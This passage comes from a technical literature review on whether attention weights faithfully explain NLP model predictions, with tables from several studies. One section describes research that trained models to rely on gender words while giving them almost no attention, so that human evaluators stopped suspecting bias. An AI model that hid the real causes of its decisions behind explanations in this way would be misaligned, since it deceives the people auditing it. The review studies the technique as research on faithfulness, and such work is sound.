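| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The ranges cover the averages for the two labels. The simple encoder transforms each word's vector separately and shows much higher agreement, which suggests that mixing context into each word's vector causes much of the mismatch in the recurrent models.

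Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, so in a long text it depends almost entirely on words too pale to notice in a highlight. Only 0.4% of the pairs in a 1,000-word text include either of the top two words, compared with about 20% in a 19-word sentence. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement might be strong for the top few words and weak for the rest. They also point out that gradients and leave-one-out usually agree better with each other than either does with attention, although noise from unimportant words should weaken that agreement too. So noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it remains unclear how often the measures pick the same top word.

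### Moving the peak to another word

Their next experiments are more relevant to peaked highlights. They kept a trained model's encoder states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the change was small even though one word had held a large share of the weight.

They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 (ln 2) for weights that don't overlap at all. In every dataset, they found many texts for which very different weights gave practically the same output. Such weights were somewhat harder to find for texts with a high top weight, but the trend was weak.

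One of their examples is a negative film review in which the original highlight emphasised "waste" and the model gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. The search moved the emphasis to "was", and the probability stayed at 1%. Shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. So the prediction didn't depend on the peak being on "waste". But this doesn't show that the word "waste" was unimportant. The experiment changes how the model weights the encoder states but leaves the text unchanged, so the state at "was" may still contain information from "waste".

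The diabetes notes with a positive label were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace attribute this to the few telltale words in such notes.

### The same tests on longer hospital records

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the work on two sets of hospital records. Inputs averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens, depending on the task. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple encoder. In most cases they could again change the attention weights without changing the prediction.

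They also replaced the learned weights with weights from a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed coefficient. They took the absolute value of the coefficient at each position and applied softmax. The table shows the AUC for each task.

| Predicted outcome | No attention | Learned attention | Regression weights swapped in after training | Regression weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
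| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention clearly helped these models, but the specific weights they learned were often replaceable. The small gain for knee surgery isn't meaningful because the test set contained only 48 complications. Swapping the weights after training reduced performance more on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure for rare outcomes, which fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for deaths and from 0.58 to 0.48 for acute conditions.

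The regression weights also favour predictive words, so this swap replaces one sensible highlight with another. It shows that two different highlights can accompany nearly the same prediction, but not that every highlight can. This is still a problem for a clinician, because if equally good weights would have put a different word on top, the top word can't be the only reason for the prediction.

### Removing the top item

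In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different label. They did this after the encoder, so they tested the importance of an encoder state rather than the original word. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

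Their detailed results come from models that weight words within each sentence and then weight the sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label for about 9% of the questions from Yahoo Answers, 14% of the film reviews, and 10% of the reviews from Amazon and Yelp. The Amazon reviews had only 4.3 sentences on average. In 84% to 90% of texts, the label didn't change when either the top sentence or a randomly chosen other sentence was removed.

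The sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output probabilities more than the random one. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher, the difference in effect was often close to zero. The difference became clearly larger only when the gap in weight was larger still, which happens when one item has nearly all the weight. Very peaked attention was therefore a better guide to a sentence's effect than moderately peaked attention.

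A label that survives the removal doesn't prove that the top item contributed little. With a linear final layer and two labels, the output z (before conversion to a probability) is again the weighted average of what the states would give alone. If the top state has weight α₁ and would give z₁, removing it and rescaling the rest gives

z′ = (z − α₁z₁) / (1 − α₁)

Suppose a word has 90% of the weight and z₁ = 3, while the other states give 0.5 on average. The word supplies 2.7 of the total output of 2.75. Without it, the output is 0.5 and the probability falls from 94% to 62%, but the label is the same because the output is still positive. The model could therefore have reached the same decision without the word that dominated the calculation. Serrano and Smith similarly point out that a question about sport may mention the subject in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

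### How many items must go before the label changes?

To deal with repeated evidence, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after few removals. They compared removing items in order of attention weight with removing them in random order, in order of gradient (how strongly the output responds to a change in each attention weight), and in order of the product of gradient and weight.

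Attention often beat the random order but did worse than the gradients in models with an encoder. In 10 of the 16 such models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention to change the label for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. The researchers left out texts whose label never changed.

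Single-layer models with recurrent encoders often kept predicting the same label until a large fraction of the words had been removed, even though the texts typically had over a hundred words. In some combinations of model and dataset, the label for at least half the texts changed only after nearly every word was removed. Highlighting the top two words can't explain such a decision on its own, and highlighting several hundred would be useless to a reader.

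Of the 24 models, including those without an encoder, 14 changed their label more often when the item with the largest attention weight was removed than when the item with the largest gradient was removed. Ranking by gradient still did better overall because it needed fewer removals when one wasn't enough. Attention was therefore a reasonable way to choose a single item in these tests, but the product of gradient and attention weight picked a better first item in every model.

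Far fewer items also had to be removed in models whose encoders mixed less context. The number fell when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and fell sharply when there was no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, but these models were less accurate. Among the single-layer models, leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

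### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but dispute what the alternative weights prove. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a working model would produce those weights.

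An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces their weighted states to one number. The weights have to sum to 1 and give roughly the same output, which still leaves 177 dimensions in which to vary them, so it isn't surprising that a search finds alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one.

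They ran four tests of their own:

- They trained models with equal weights on all words, to see whether the task needed attention at all.
- They trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies by chance.
- They trained an adversary, a complete model that tries to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without context, to see whether the weights pointed to useful words.

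On two news datasets, equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones, with F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 on one and 0.934 against 0.942 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because attention can hardly explain predictions that don't need it. The table gives F1 scores for the remaining four.

| Model | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
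|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
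| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the table had very different attention weights from the original model, with average divergences between 0.58 and 0.65 out of a possible 0.69. On full film reviews, it was just as accurate as the original. A fully trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with a very different highlight, which supports Jain and Wallace's main point. But on the diabetes notes, its F1 was 8.5 points lower than the original's, which fits the earlier evidence that those predictions depend on a few words.

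On film reviews, the word-by-word model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, probably because the adversary's encoder had moved the useful information to the states of uninformative words. The word-by-word model did better with the original model's weights than with the weights it learned for itself. Ordinary training thus seems to direct attention towards words that are useful even without context. Some of the benefit may still come from context, because the original recurrent model had processed the whole text before it set the weights.

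When ordinary models were trained from different random starts, their attention was fairly stable on single sentences from film reviews but differed a lot on notes without a diabetes diagnosis. Finding an alternative highlight with very different weights is therefore less remarkable for such a note. Even if the highlight for a "no diabetes" prediction has a clear peak, another training run might have put it elsewhere.

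Jain and Wallace's results rule out the claim that the model made its prediction only because it attended to the highlighted word. Their broader conclusion, that standard attention provides no meaningful explanation, goes too far, since an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but weights that help another model aren't necessarily faithful to the first one. Wiegreffe and Pinter also agree with Jain and Wallace that nobody should treat attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

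### Masking words and retraining

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) retrained the model after each removal to avoid testing it on texts unlike its training data, which is a problem with LIME. They masked the highest-ranked 10% of tokens in every text, trained a new model, ranked the remaining tokens again, and masked another 10%. If the ranking is good, performance should fall faster than it does when they mask random tokens.

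Repeating the ranking accounts for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may use only "great". After that word is masked, the retrained model can switch to "liked", and the new ranking should reflect that.

They summarised each curve with a score that is 0 if the ranking does no better than random masking and 100 if performance immediately falls to the level of a fully masked text. The results for the recurrent model with attention were as follows.

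| Texts | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anaemia notes | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |

Attention was among the best measures on every dataset except the film-review sentences. It also did well on three sets of simple artificial questions, with scores from 66.5 to 77.7. The gradient rankings were often worse, which undermines the use of gradients as a standard for judging attention. The diabetes and anaemia notes had similar values of Kendall's τ, yet attention scored 66.5 on one and 7.6 on the other. A developer therefore couldn't have used a weak rank correlation to decide which of the two highlights to trust.

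Performance usually fell most when the top-ranked 10% or 20% of tokens were removed, so the top of the rankings was more reliable than the rest. How closely this matches a highlight of one or two words depends on the length of the text. In a 20-word sentence, 10% is two words, but in a 2,200-word hospital note it is 220.

Retraining also produces a new model at every step, so the scores describe how well attention works for a type of model on a task. They can't confirm the highlight for one prediction by one deployed classifier. The masks can also reveal the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues conclude that this leak can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but not more. They didn't score attention in RoBERTa, the transformer they tested, because of the problem of combining its attention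 heads.

### Keeping the peak and flattening the rest

A two-label classifier can reach the same answer in many ways, whereas a translation model has to choose each word from a large vocabulary. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) studied a recurrent model that translated German into English. At each step they changed the attention weights over the German sentence and checked whether the model still produced the same English word. They restored the original weights before the next step, so the changes didn't accumulate.

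The table separates content words from function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as well as words such as "the" and "of". Function words made up 68% of the output.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest weight, spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |
| Give the top state all the weight | 71% | 83% |
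| Remove the top state | 52% | 15% |
| Give all states equal weight | 53% | 11% |
| Shuffle the weights, moving the peak | 33% | 6% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |

When only the top source state kept its original weight and the others shared the rest equally, 86% of the model's words stayed the same. For most words, then, the exact distribution of weight below the peak didn't matter. The remaining weight as a whole could still matter, because even when spread evenly it gives the model a rough summary of the whole German sentence. When the top state got all the weight, the share of unchanged words fell to about 75%, with most of the loss among function words.

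The result also depends on how much weight the tail originally had, which Moradi and colleagues don't report. If the top state already had 95%, flattening the other 5% would change little, whatever those states contained. About one word in seven changed, so the pattern in the tail sometimes affected the outcome.

For content words, the peak was much more informative than in the classification tests, since only 15% of the words stayed the same without the top state. One exception was "accessible", which the model still produced after the peak moved from the German word "verfügbar" (available) to "alle" (all). The researchers tried several ways of moving the peak, and at least one of them left the word unchanged for 21% of content words and 68% of function words. These are minimum figures because they tried only a few alternatives.

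Many of the words that the model still produced under alternative attention weights are easy to guess from the English already written. It produced 88% of its uses of "bit" and 94% of its end-of-sentence markers under at least one alternative set of weights. For such words, an attention highlight over the German sentence leaves out an important source of evidence, the translation so far.

### Does the same peak appear when the model is trained again?

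A highlight is less convincing if retraining produces an equally accurate model whose attention peaks on a different input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, using a Korean health survey of 33,065 people. Their models predicted who had diabetes from 127 variables, such as age, blood sugar and smoking. They trained each model ten times on overlapping parts of the data and measured how concentrated the attention weights were and how strongly they correlated between runs.

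Two of the four models used ordinary attention, with either one set of weights or 20 sets combined. The other two drew their attention values from a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and variance.

| Model | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equally weighted variables | Average correlation between runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one set of weights | 0.236 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.948 |
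| Ordinary, 20 sets | 0.048 | 21 | 0.10 | 0.968 |
| Gaussian, one set | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.965 |
| Gaussian, 20 sets | 0.01 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.976 |

The model with the most concentrated attention was accurate, but its weights differed almost completely from one run to the next. The largest weight can't be smaller than the Herfindahl index, so it must have averaged at least 24%. Yet no single variable averaged more than 6.2% over the ten runs, so different variables must have had the largest weight in different runs. Someone who saw only one run could easily have mistaken its top variable for a stable finding.

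Flatter attention is not necessarily more trustworthy. With 127 equal weights, the Herfindahl index would be 0.008, so attention in the Gaussian models was close to uniform. In the model with a correlation of 0.99, the variable for walking averaged 5% of the attention, about six times an equal share, and the next variable averaged 1.7%. A slight but repeated preference for walking could account for much of the agreement. None of the four models ranked fasting blood sugar among its top variables, although doctors use it to diagnose diabetes.

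The Gaussian models had flatter weights than the ordinary ones, but they also had extra layers and a different training objective, with a penalty that tends to keep the weights small and similar. The study can't separate the effect of the flatter weights from the effects of these other changes.

This result also doesn't carry over directly to text, because a survey column always has the same meaning, while a word's position and context vary. Kim and colleagues also coded missing answers as 99,999 and scaled all other values to between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on a missing answer could have had a huge effect. The disagreement between runs is a good reason to retrain a text classifier several times and compare its highlights, but we can't use it to predict how much they would differ.

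### Learning which heads to trust

In current language models, averaging attention over all heads can hide the few heads that attend to the relevant words. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini read a football report and was asked for a player's shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards. One head attended to the three relevant distances in the report (27, 21 and 25), while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average attention over all heads was highest on a token with no obvious connection to the answer.

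Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The importance of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

importance(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient. Plain averaging uses the same θ for every head.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers hid random halves of the input from the model and recorded the probability it gave its original answer. They then adjusted θ until the sums of the importance values correlated as closely as possible with the logits of these probabilities. They used 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. The learned coefficients then work for new texts without further removals.

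They tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one test, they removed the five sources rated most important and measured how far the answer's probability fell. In another, they checked whether the importance values predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients. It was about as good as using many removals to fit a separate formula to each text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

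Attention in these models therefore contains useful information about which tokens affect the answer, but raw weights are a poor way to read it. An AT2 highlight shows the predicted effect of removing each source, not the weights themselves. AT2 is also trained and tested on the same definition of importance, so its results don't show how well it would do under another. A good result for the top five sources doesn't guarantee that the darkest token is the most important one.

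How researchers remove a token also matters. Deleting it shifts the positions of all later tokens, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) both block attention to it instead. The second paper hides up to 20% of the context, or 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text. Such a test mostly measures the quality of a long ranking, and a method could pass it with the wrong word at the top.

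### Raw weights in more recent tests

Another way to improve on raw weights is to include the vectors they multiply. To test their contribution measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed growing shares of tokens and recorded how much worse the language model's predictions became. The measure identified important tokens better than raw attention at every removal rate, in every model and dataset they tried. It also beat two simpler corrections that used the value vectors' length but not their direction relative to the output.

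Attention can also look the same when a model succeeds and when it fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word inside the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads may have behaved differently. But a highlight based on the average couldn't have shown why the model obeyed one instruction and ignored another.

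When a model writes several steps before its answer, a word in the question can influence the answer through those steps. If the question mentions "drugs" and an early step turns this into "penicillin", the final answer may attend mostly to "penicillin". A highlight that links the answer directly to the question misses this route and could leave "drugs" pale, although the reasoning began with it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also follows influence through the generated text. On two question-answering datasets, with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this improved the faithfulness scores of all five attribution methods tested, in all 40 comparisons and by 11% on average.

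## Do narrow highlights help or mislead the people who read them?

Narrow highlights can both help and mislead readers. A few well-chosen words are often enough for people to guess what a model predicted. But people can guess correctly without learning what caused the prediction, and if the highlight leaves out the real cause, they may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It's less clear whether people mistake a narrow highlight for a precise explanation, because the available experiments changed which words were highlighted most strongly, or how much of the text people saw, rather than narrowness alone.

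### Do the top words make sense?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, asked annotators whether the three words with the largest attention weights were relevant to a model's prediction. One model classified film reviews. The other answered simple artificial questions about a text, so its attention weights also depended on the question. For each task, the annotators judged 100 examples with the model's own weights and 100 with randomly shuffled weights, mixed together.

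| Task and weights | Top three words judged relevant | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| Film reviews, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| Artificial questions, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| Artificial questions, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

The original highlights usually made sense on both tasks. Shuffling the attention weights ruined most answers to the artificial questions but few of the film-review predictions. A sensible highlight on a film review therefore didn't prove that the prediction depended on those weights.

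The annotators agreed closely with each other, but they were judging plausibility, not faithfulness. The model got 9% of the reviews wrong with its original weights, and the annotators still considered the top words relevant in about half of them. Nine reviews are too few for a firm estimate, but sensible top words didn't guarantee a correct prediction.

Attention can reflect a model's reasoning even when the input is a single text, although Vashishth and colleagues conclude that it does so only for pairs of texts. They argue that attention in a single-text classifier works like a gate that merely strengthens or weakens each encoder state, but a gate can still let through the words that matter. The diabetes-notes classifier in the previous section read single texts, and its positive predictions depended heavily on the attention weights.

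Short highlights can also leave out evidence for the other label. In one of their examples, a review called a film great and then regretted that it wasn't available on home video. The top three words were "great", "too" and "bad", which point towards both labels. A display of only the top word would have shown readers just one side of the evidence.

### Guessing the prediction from a few words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication. An explainer picks some words from a text, and a reader who sees only those words tries to guess the classifier's prediction. Their score is

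success rate = texts where the guess matches the prediction / all texts

The guess has to match the prediction even if the prediction is wrong. The reader can be a person or a simple program.

In the human test, two people per task guessed the predictions for 200 texts after seeing the selected words as a shuffled word cloud. One task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The other was deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For this task, people saw the whole second sentence but only selected words from the first.

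| How the explainer chose words | Film reviews: words shown | Film reviews: success | Sentence pairs: words shown | Sentence pairs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weights | 5 | 89% | 4 | 72% |
| Largest input times gradient | 5 | 74% | 4 | 66% |
| Training together with a simulated reader | 2.7 on average | 97% | 2.8 on average | 58% |

Five words chosen by attention conveyed most film-review predictions, and the trained explainer did better with about three. On sentence pairs, the simulated reader succeeded 94% of the time with the trained explainer's words, but people said they were unsure about 65% of the examples. A few words can therefore work well for the program the explainer was trained with and still be nearly useless to a person.

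Selected words can also mislead because they lose their context. One negative review of an old detective series praised little except the theme music. The five highest-weighted words were "wished", "excellent", "remembered", "miscast" and "figuring", and the simulated reader guessed that the classifier had predicted a positive review, when it had predicted a negative one. The classifier's encoder state at "excellent" could include information about what was excellent, but the word alone doesn't convey it.

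### How many words are enough?

As Treviso and Martins showed the simulated reader more words, its success on film reviews and sentence pairs first rose and then fell. The reader needs to see some words to learn anything about how the classifier behaves, but if it sees all of them, it can't tell which ones the explainer rated as important and has to classify the text independently.

They also tested a translation model. A simulated reader saw the translation so far and some words from the source sentence, and had to guess the model's next word.

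| Source words shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the largest attention weights | 22.0% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 62.6% |
| Success with the largest input times gradient | 22.0% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 40.3% |

The word with the largest attention weight provided almost all the improvement. A narrow highlight suits this task, because a word in a translation often corresponds to a single word in the source. But the reader was a program, so the result doesn't show how many words a person would need.

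Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied the length of the highlights they showed people. They built a model that selects between 10% and 50% of a film review and bases its prediction on that selection. The 110 participants saw only the selected words, with ellipses in place of the rest, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. The study used 100 reviews, all of which the model had classified correctly.

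People guessed correctly 61% of the time when they saw the selected 10% of the text, and 63% of the time when they saw a random 10%. Their accuracy rose with longer selections and began to level off at around 40% of the text.

This seems to conflict with the 89% success of five words chosen by attention. A 10% selection from a 280-word review, the average length in Treviso and Martins' data, would contain 28 words, so the number of words can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues' model favours continuous passages, whereas attention can pick strong opinion words from anywhere in the review. The two studies also used different reviews and participants, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

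Both studies hid the rest of the text, which an ordinary highlight leaves visible. When people can read the whole review, they can often guess its label without any highlighting. They need the highlight to find out which words the model relied on, and neither experiment tested whether they could do that.

### A correct guess doesn't identify the cause

The trained explainer in *The Explanation Game* shows how a reader can recover a prediction without learning its cause. During training, the explainer saw the classifier's prediction with probability β before choosing its words. Treviso and Martins varied β and measured the variety of the words it chose across all the film reviews. They report this variety as an entropy. Assuming the unit is bits, the last column converts it into the number of equally common words with the same entropy.

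| Explainer | Success with the simulated reader | Equivalent number of equally common words |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weights | 94.4% | 670 |
| Trained, β = 0 | 93.0% | 71 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 98.5% | 66 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 99.7% | 50 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 99.9% | 13 |

When the explainer always had access to the classifier's prediction, communication was almost perfect, but the explainer's vocabulary shrank to the equivalent of 13 words. Those words may have become little more than a code for the label. An explainer could select "excellent" whenever the classifier predicts a positive review and the word occurs in the text, even if the classifier relied on something else.

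Treviso and Martins discouraged such codes by barring the explainer from choosing very common words such as "the" and by rewarding it during training for reproducing the classifier's internal states. They used β = 0.2 for the human test. These measures make a trivial code less likely, but they don't show that the chosen words caused the prediction, so the 97% success on film reviews is evidence of good communication rather than faithfulness.

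The same problem could arise with the hospital note from earlier, "age 84 with chronic kidney disease". Suppose the classifier predicts a long stay because of "kidney disease", but the highlight shows only "84". A doctor would probably guess the prediction correctly and misunderstand the reason for it.

### Hiding a cause from the reader

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

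penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when A is 0 and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

Their main example was a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender a strong clue. A recurrent model was 96.4% accurate with the gender words and 93.3% accurate without them. The penalty reduced attention on gender words from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

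The model can do this because its recurrent encoder mixes context into every state. In a related task, where pronouns determined the answer, the researchers trained a model with the penalty and then set the attention weights on all pronouns to zero. The model still got more than 99% of the answers right.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies for each of three models. For each biography, the students said whether they suspected that gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

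| Highlight | Predictions where students suspected gender | Trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Adversarial attention, usually on one uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender information. The students trusted the deceptive highlights almost as much as the ordinary ones, probably because the highlighting had moved to words such as "medicine" that seem relevant to the job.

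The adversarial attention, produced with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, is the closest these experiments come to testing extreme narrowness. The students gave it the lowest possible rating, so people don't automatically believe a highlight because it points to a single word. But the word was also uninformative, so the study can't show whether the students objected to the narrowness or to the choice of word. They might have been convinced by a dark highlight on a single informative word, such as "surgery".

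The 0% figures mean that the students had no reason to suspect gender. They could answer "no" without being sure that it had played no part. We also can't treat 66% as the correct answer, because the study didn't measure how many individual predictions depended on gender. With only three students and one task, the exact figures matter less than the fact that suspicion disappeared completely.

Ordinary training could also produce a highlight that colours only "medicine" and hides the model's use of "Ms.", even if its developers never tried to conceal it.

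### How people read dark and pale words

A reader might also misunderstand a faithful highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues coloured the words of 150 short reviews at random. They asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model. Because the colours were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of its length, meaning and position.

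Colour had the strongest influence, but people also compared words with each other, so the same shade seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. Some people treated very pale words as if the model had ignored them, and one participant wrote that it "probably didn't even notice" a pale surname. People also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which suggests that they combined the colours with their own judgement.

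If people read peaked highlights in the same way, one very dark word could make the others seem irrelevant. This would seriously mislead readers of a long text, where the words that look white can hold most of the weight. This is an inference, because nobody in the study saw a long text with one dark word. The evidence for the comparison effect is also mixed, because it appeared again in a second English experiment with colours from a real attribution method, but not in a German one.

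*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with random colours. A moderately coloured word seemed more important when the word to its left was darker and the two formed a phrase. An unrelated darker neighbour had the opposite effect. In "kidney disease", a dark "kidney" might therefore make "disease" seem more important than its own colour suggests. The experiment found no significant effect of a word's colour rank. The effect of neighbouring words changed when the colours came from a real attribution method, so designers can't correct for it with one simple rule.

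Replacing the colours with bars solves only part of the problem. In experiments by Schuff and colleagues, bars on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 removed the influence of word length, which matters with colours because longer words have more coloured area. The bars also lowered importance ratings overall, but they didn't remove the effect of a word's rank, although the researchers had expected them to.

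Sharp contrasts may make image explanations look more convincing. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), people more often judged that a heatmap matched the object in a picture when the heatmap's values were close to all-or-nothing. Such a heatmap isn't necessarily narrow, because it can mark a large region. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested image heatmaps in three colour schemes with 455 people. Average accuracy was 51% and average confidence was 73%, so confidence is a poor guide to whether people understood a heatmap.

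### The experiment that is missing

Two recent studies of text explanations don't compare narrow highlights with broad ones. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare word highlights with written explanations of why a classifier considered a review fake. People rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness, but these ratings can't show whether they understood the classifier better. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) also highlights the top words of a text, but varies the kind of feedback people can give the system.

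*HoT* (2025), which describes a way for language models to highlight the facts that support their answers, raises the concern that highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. A possible remedy is to fade the highlights that a second model rates as low-confidence. That model gave low ratings to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers, compared with 6.0% in correct ones. But it gave high ratings to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so most of them wouldn't be faded. The test didn't measure whether fading changes what readers believe.

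None of these studies isolates the effect of narrowness, and a brief search for others from 2025 and 2026 found none that does. A suitable experiment would keep the text, the prediction and the top word the same, and vary only how many other words are highlighted. It would ask people what the model would do if "84" became "24" and how sure they are, then compare their predictions with what the model does. If narrower highlights made people more confident but no more accurate, that would be direct evidence that they mistake narrowness for precision.

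## Does sparse attention give better explanations?

Sparse attention makes highlights shorter, but tests haven't shown that it reliably makes them a better guide to which words influenced a prediction. Functions such as sparsemax and entmax replace softmax and can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The weighted average then leaves out that token's encoder state, but the token can still affect the output because other encoder states hold some of its information.

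### From scores to exact zeros

The possible lists of attention weights form a set that mathematicians call the simplex. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed projecting the scores onto the simplex, which means choosing the list of weights that minimises the squared distance to the scores:

Σ (αᵢ − eᵢ)²

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

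αᵢ = max(eᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. For scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0, τ is 1.25. The top two tokens get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the other two get 0 because their scores are below τ.

Entmax is a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax. A number a, which has to be above 1, controls how sparse the weights are:

αᵢ = max((a − 1)eᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

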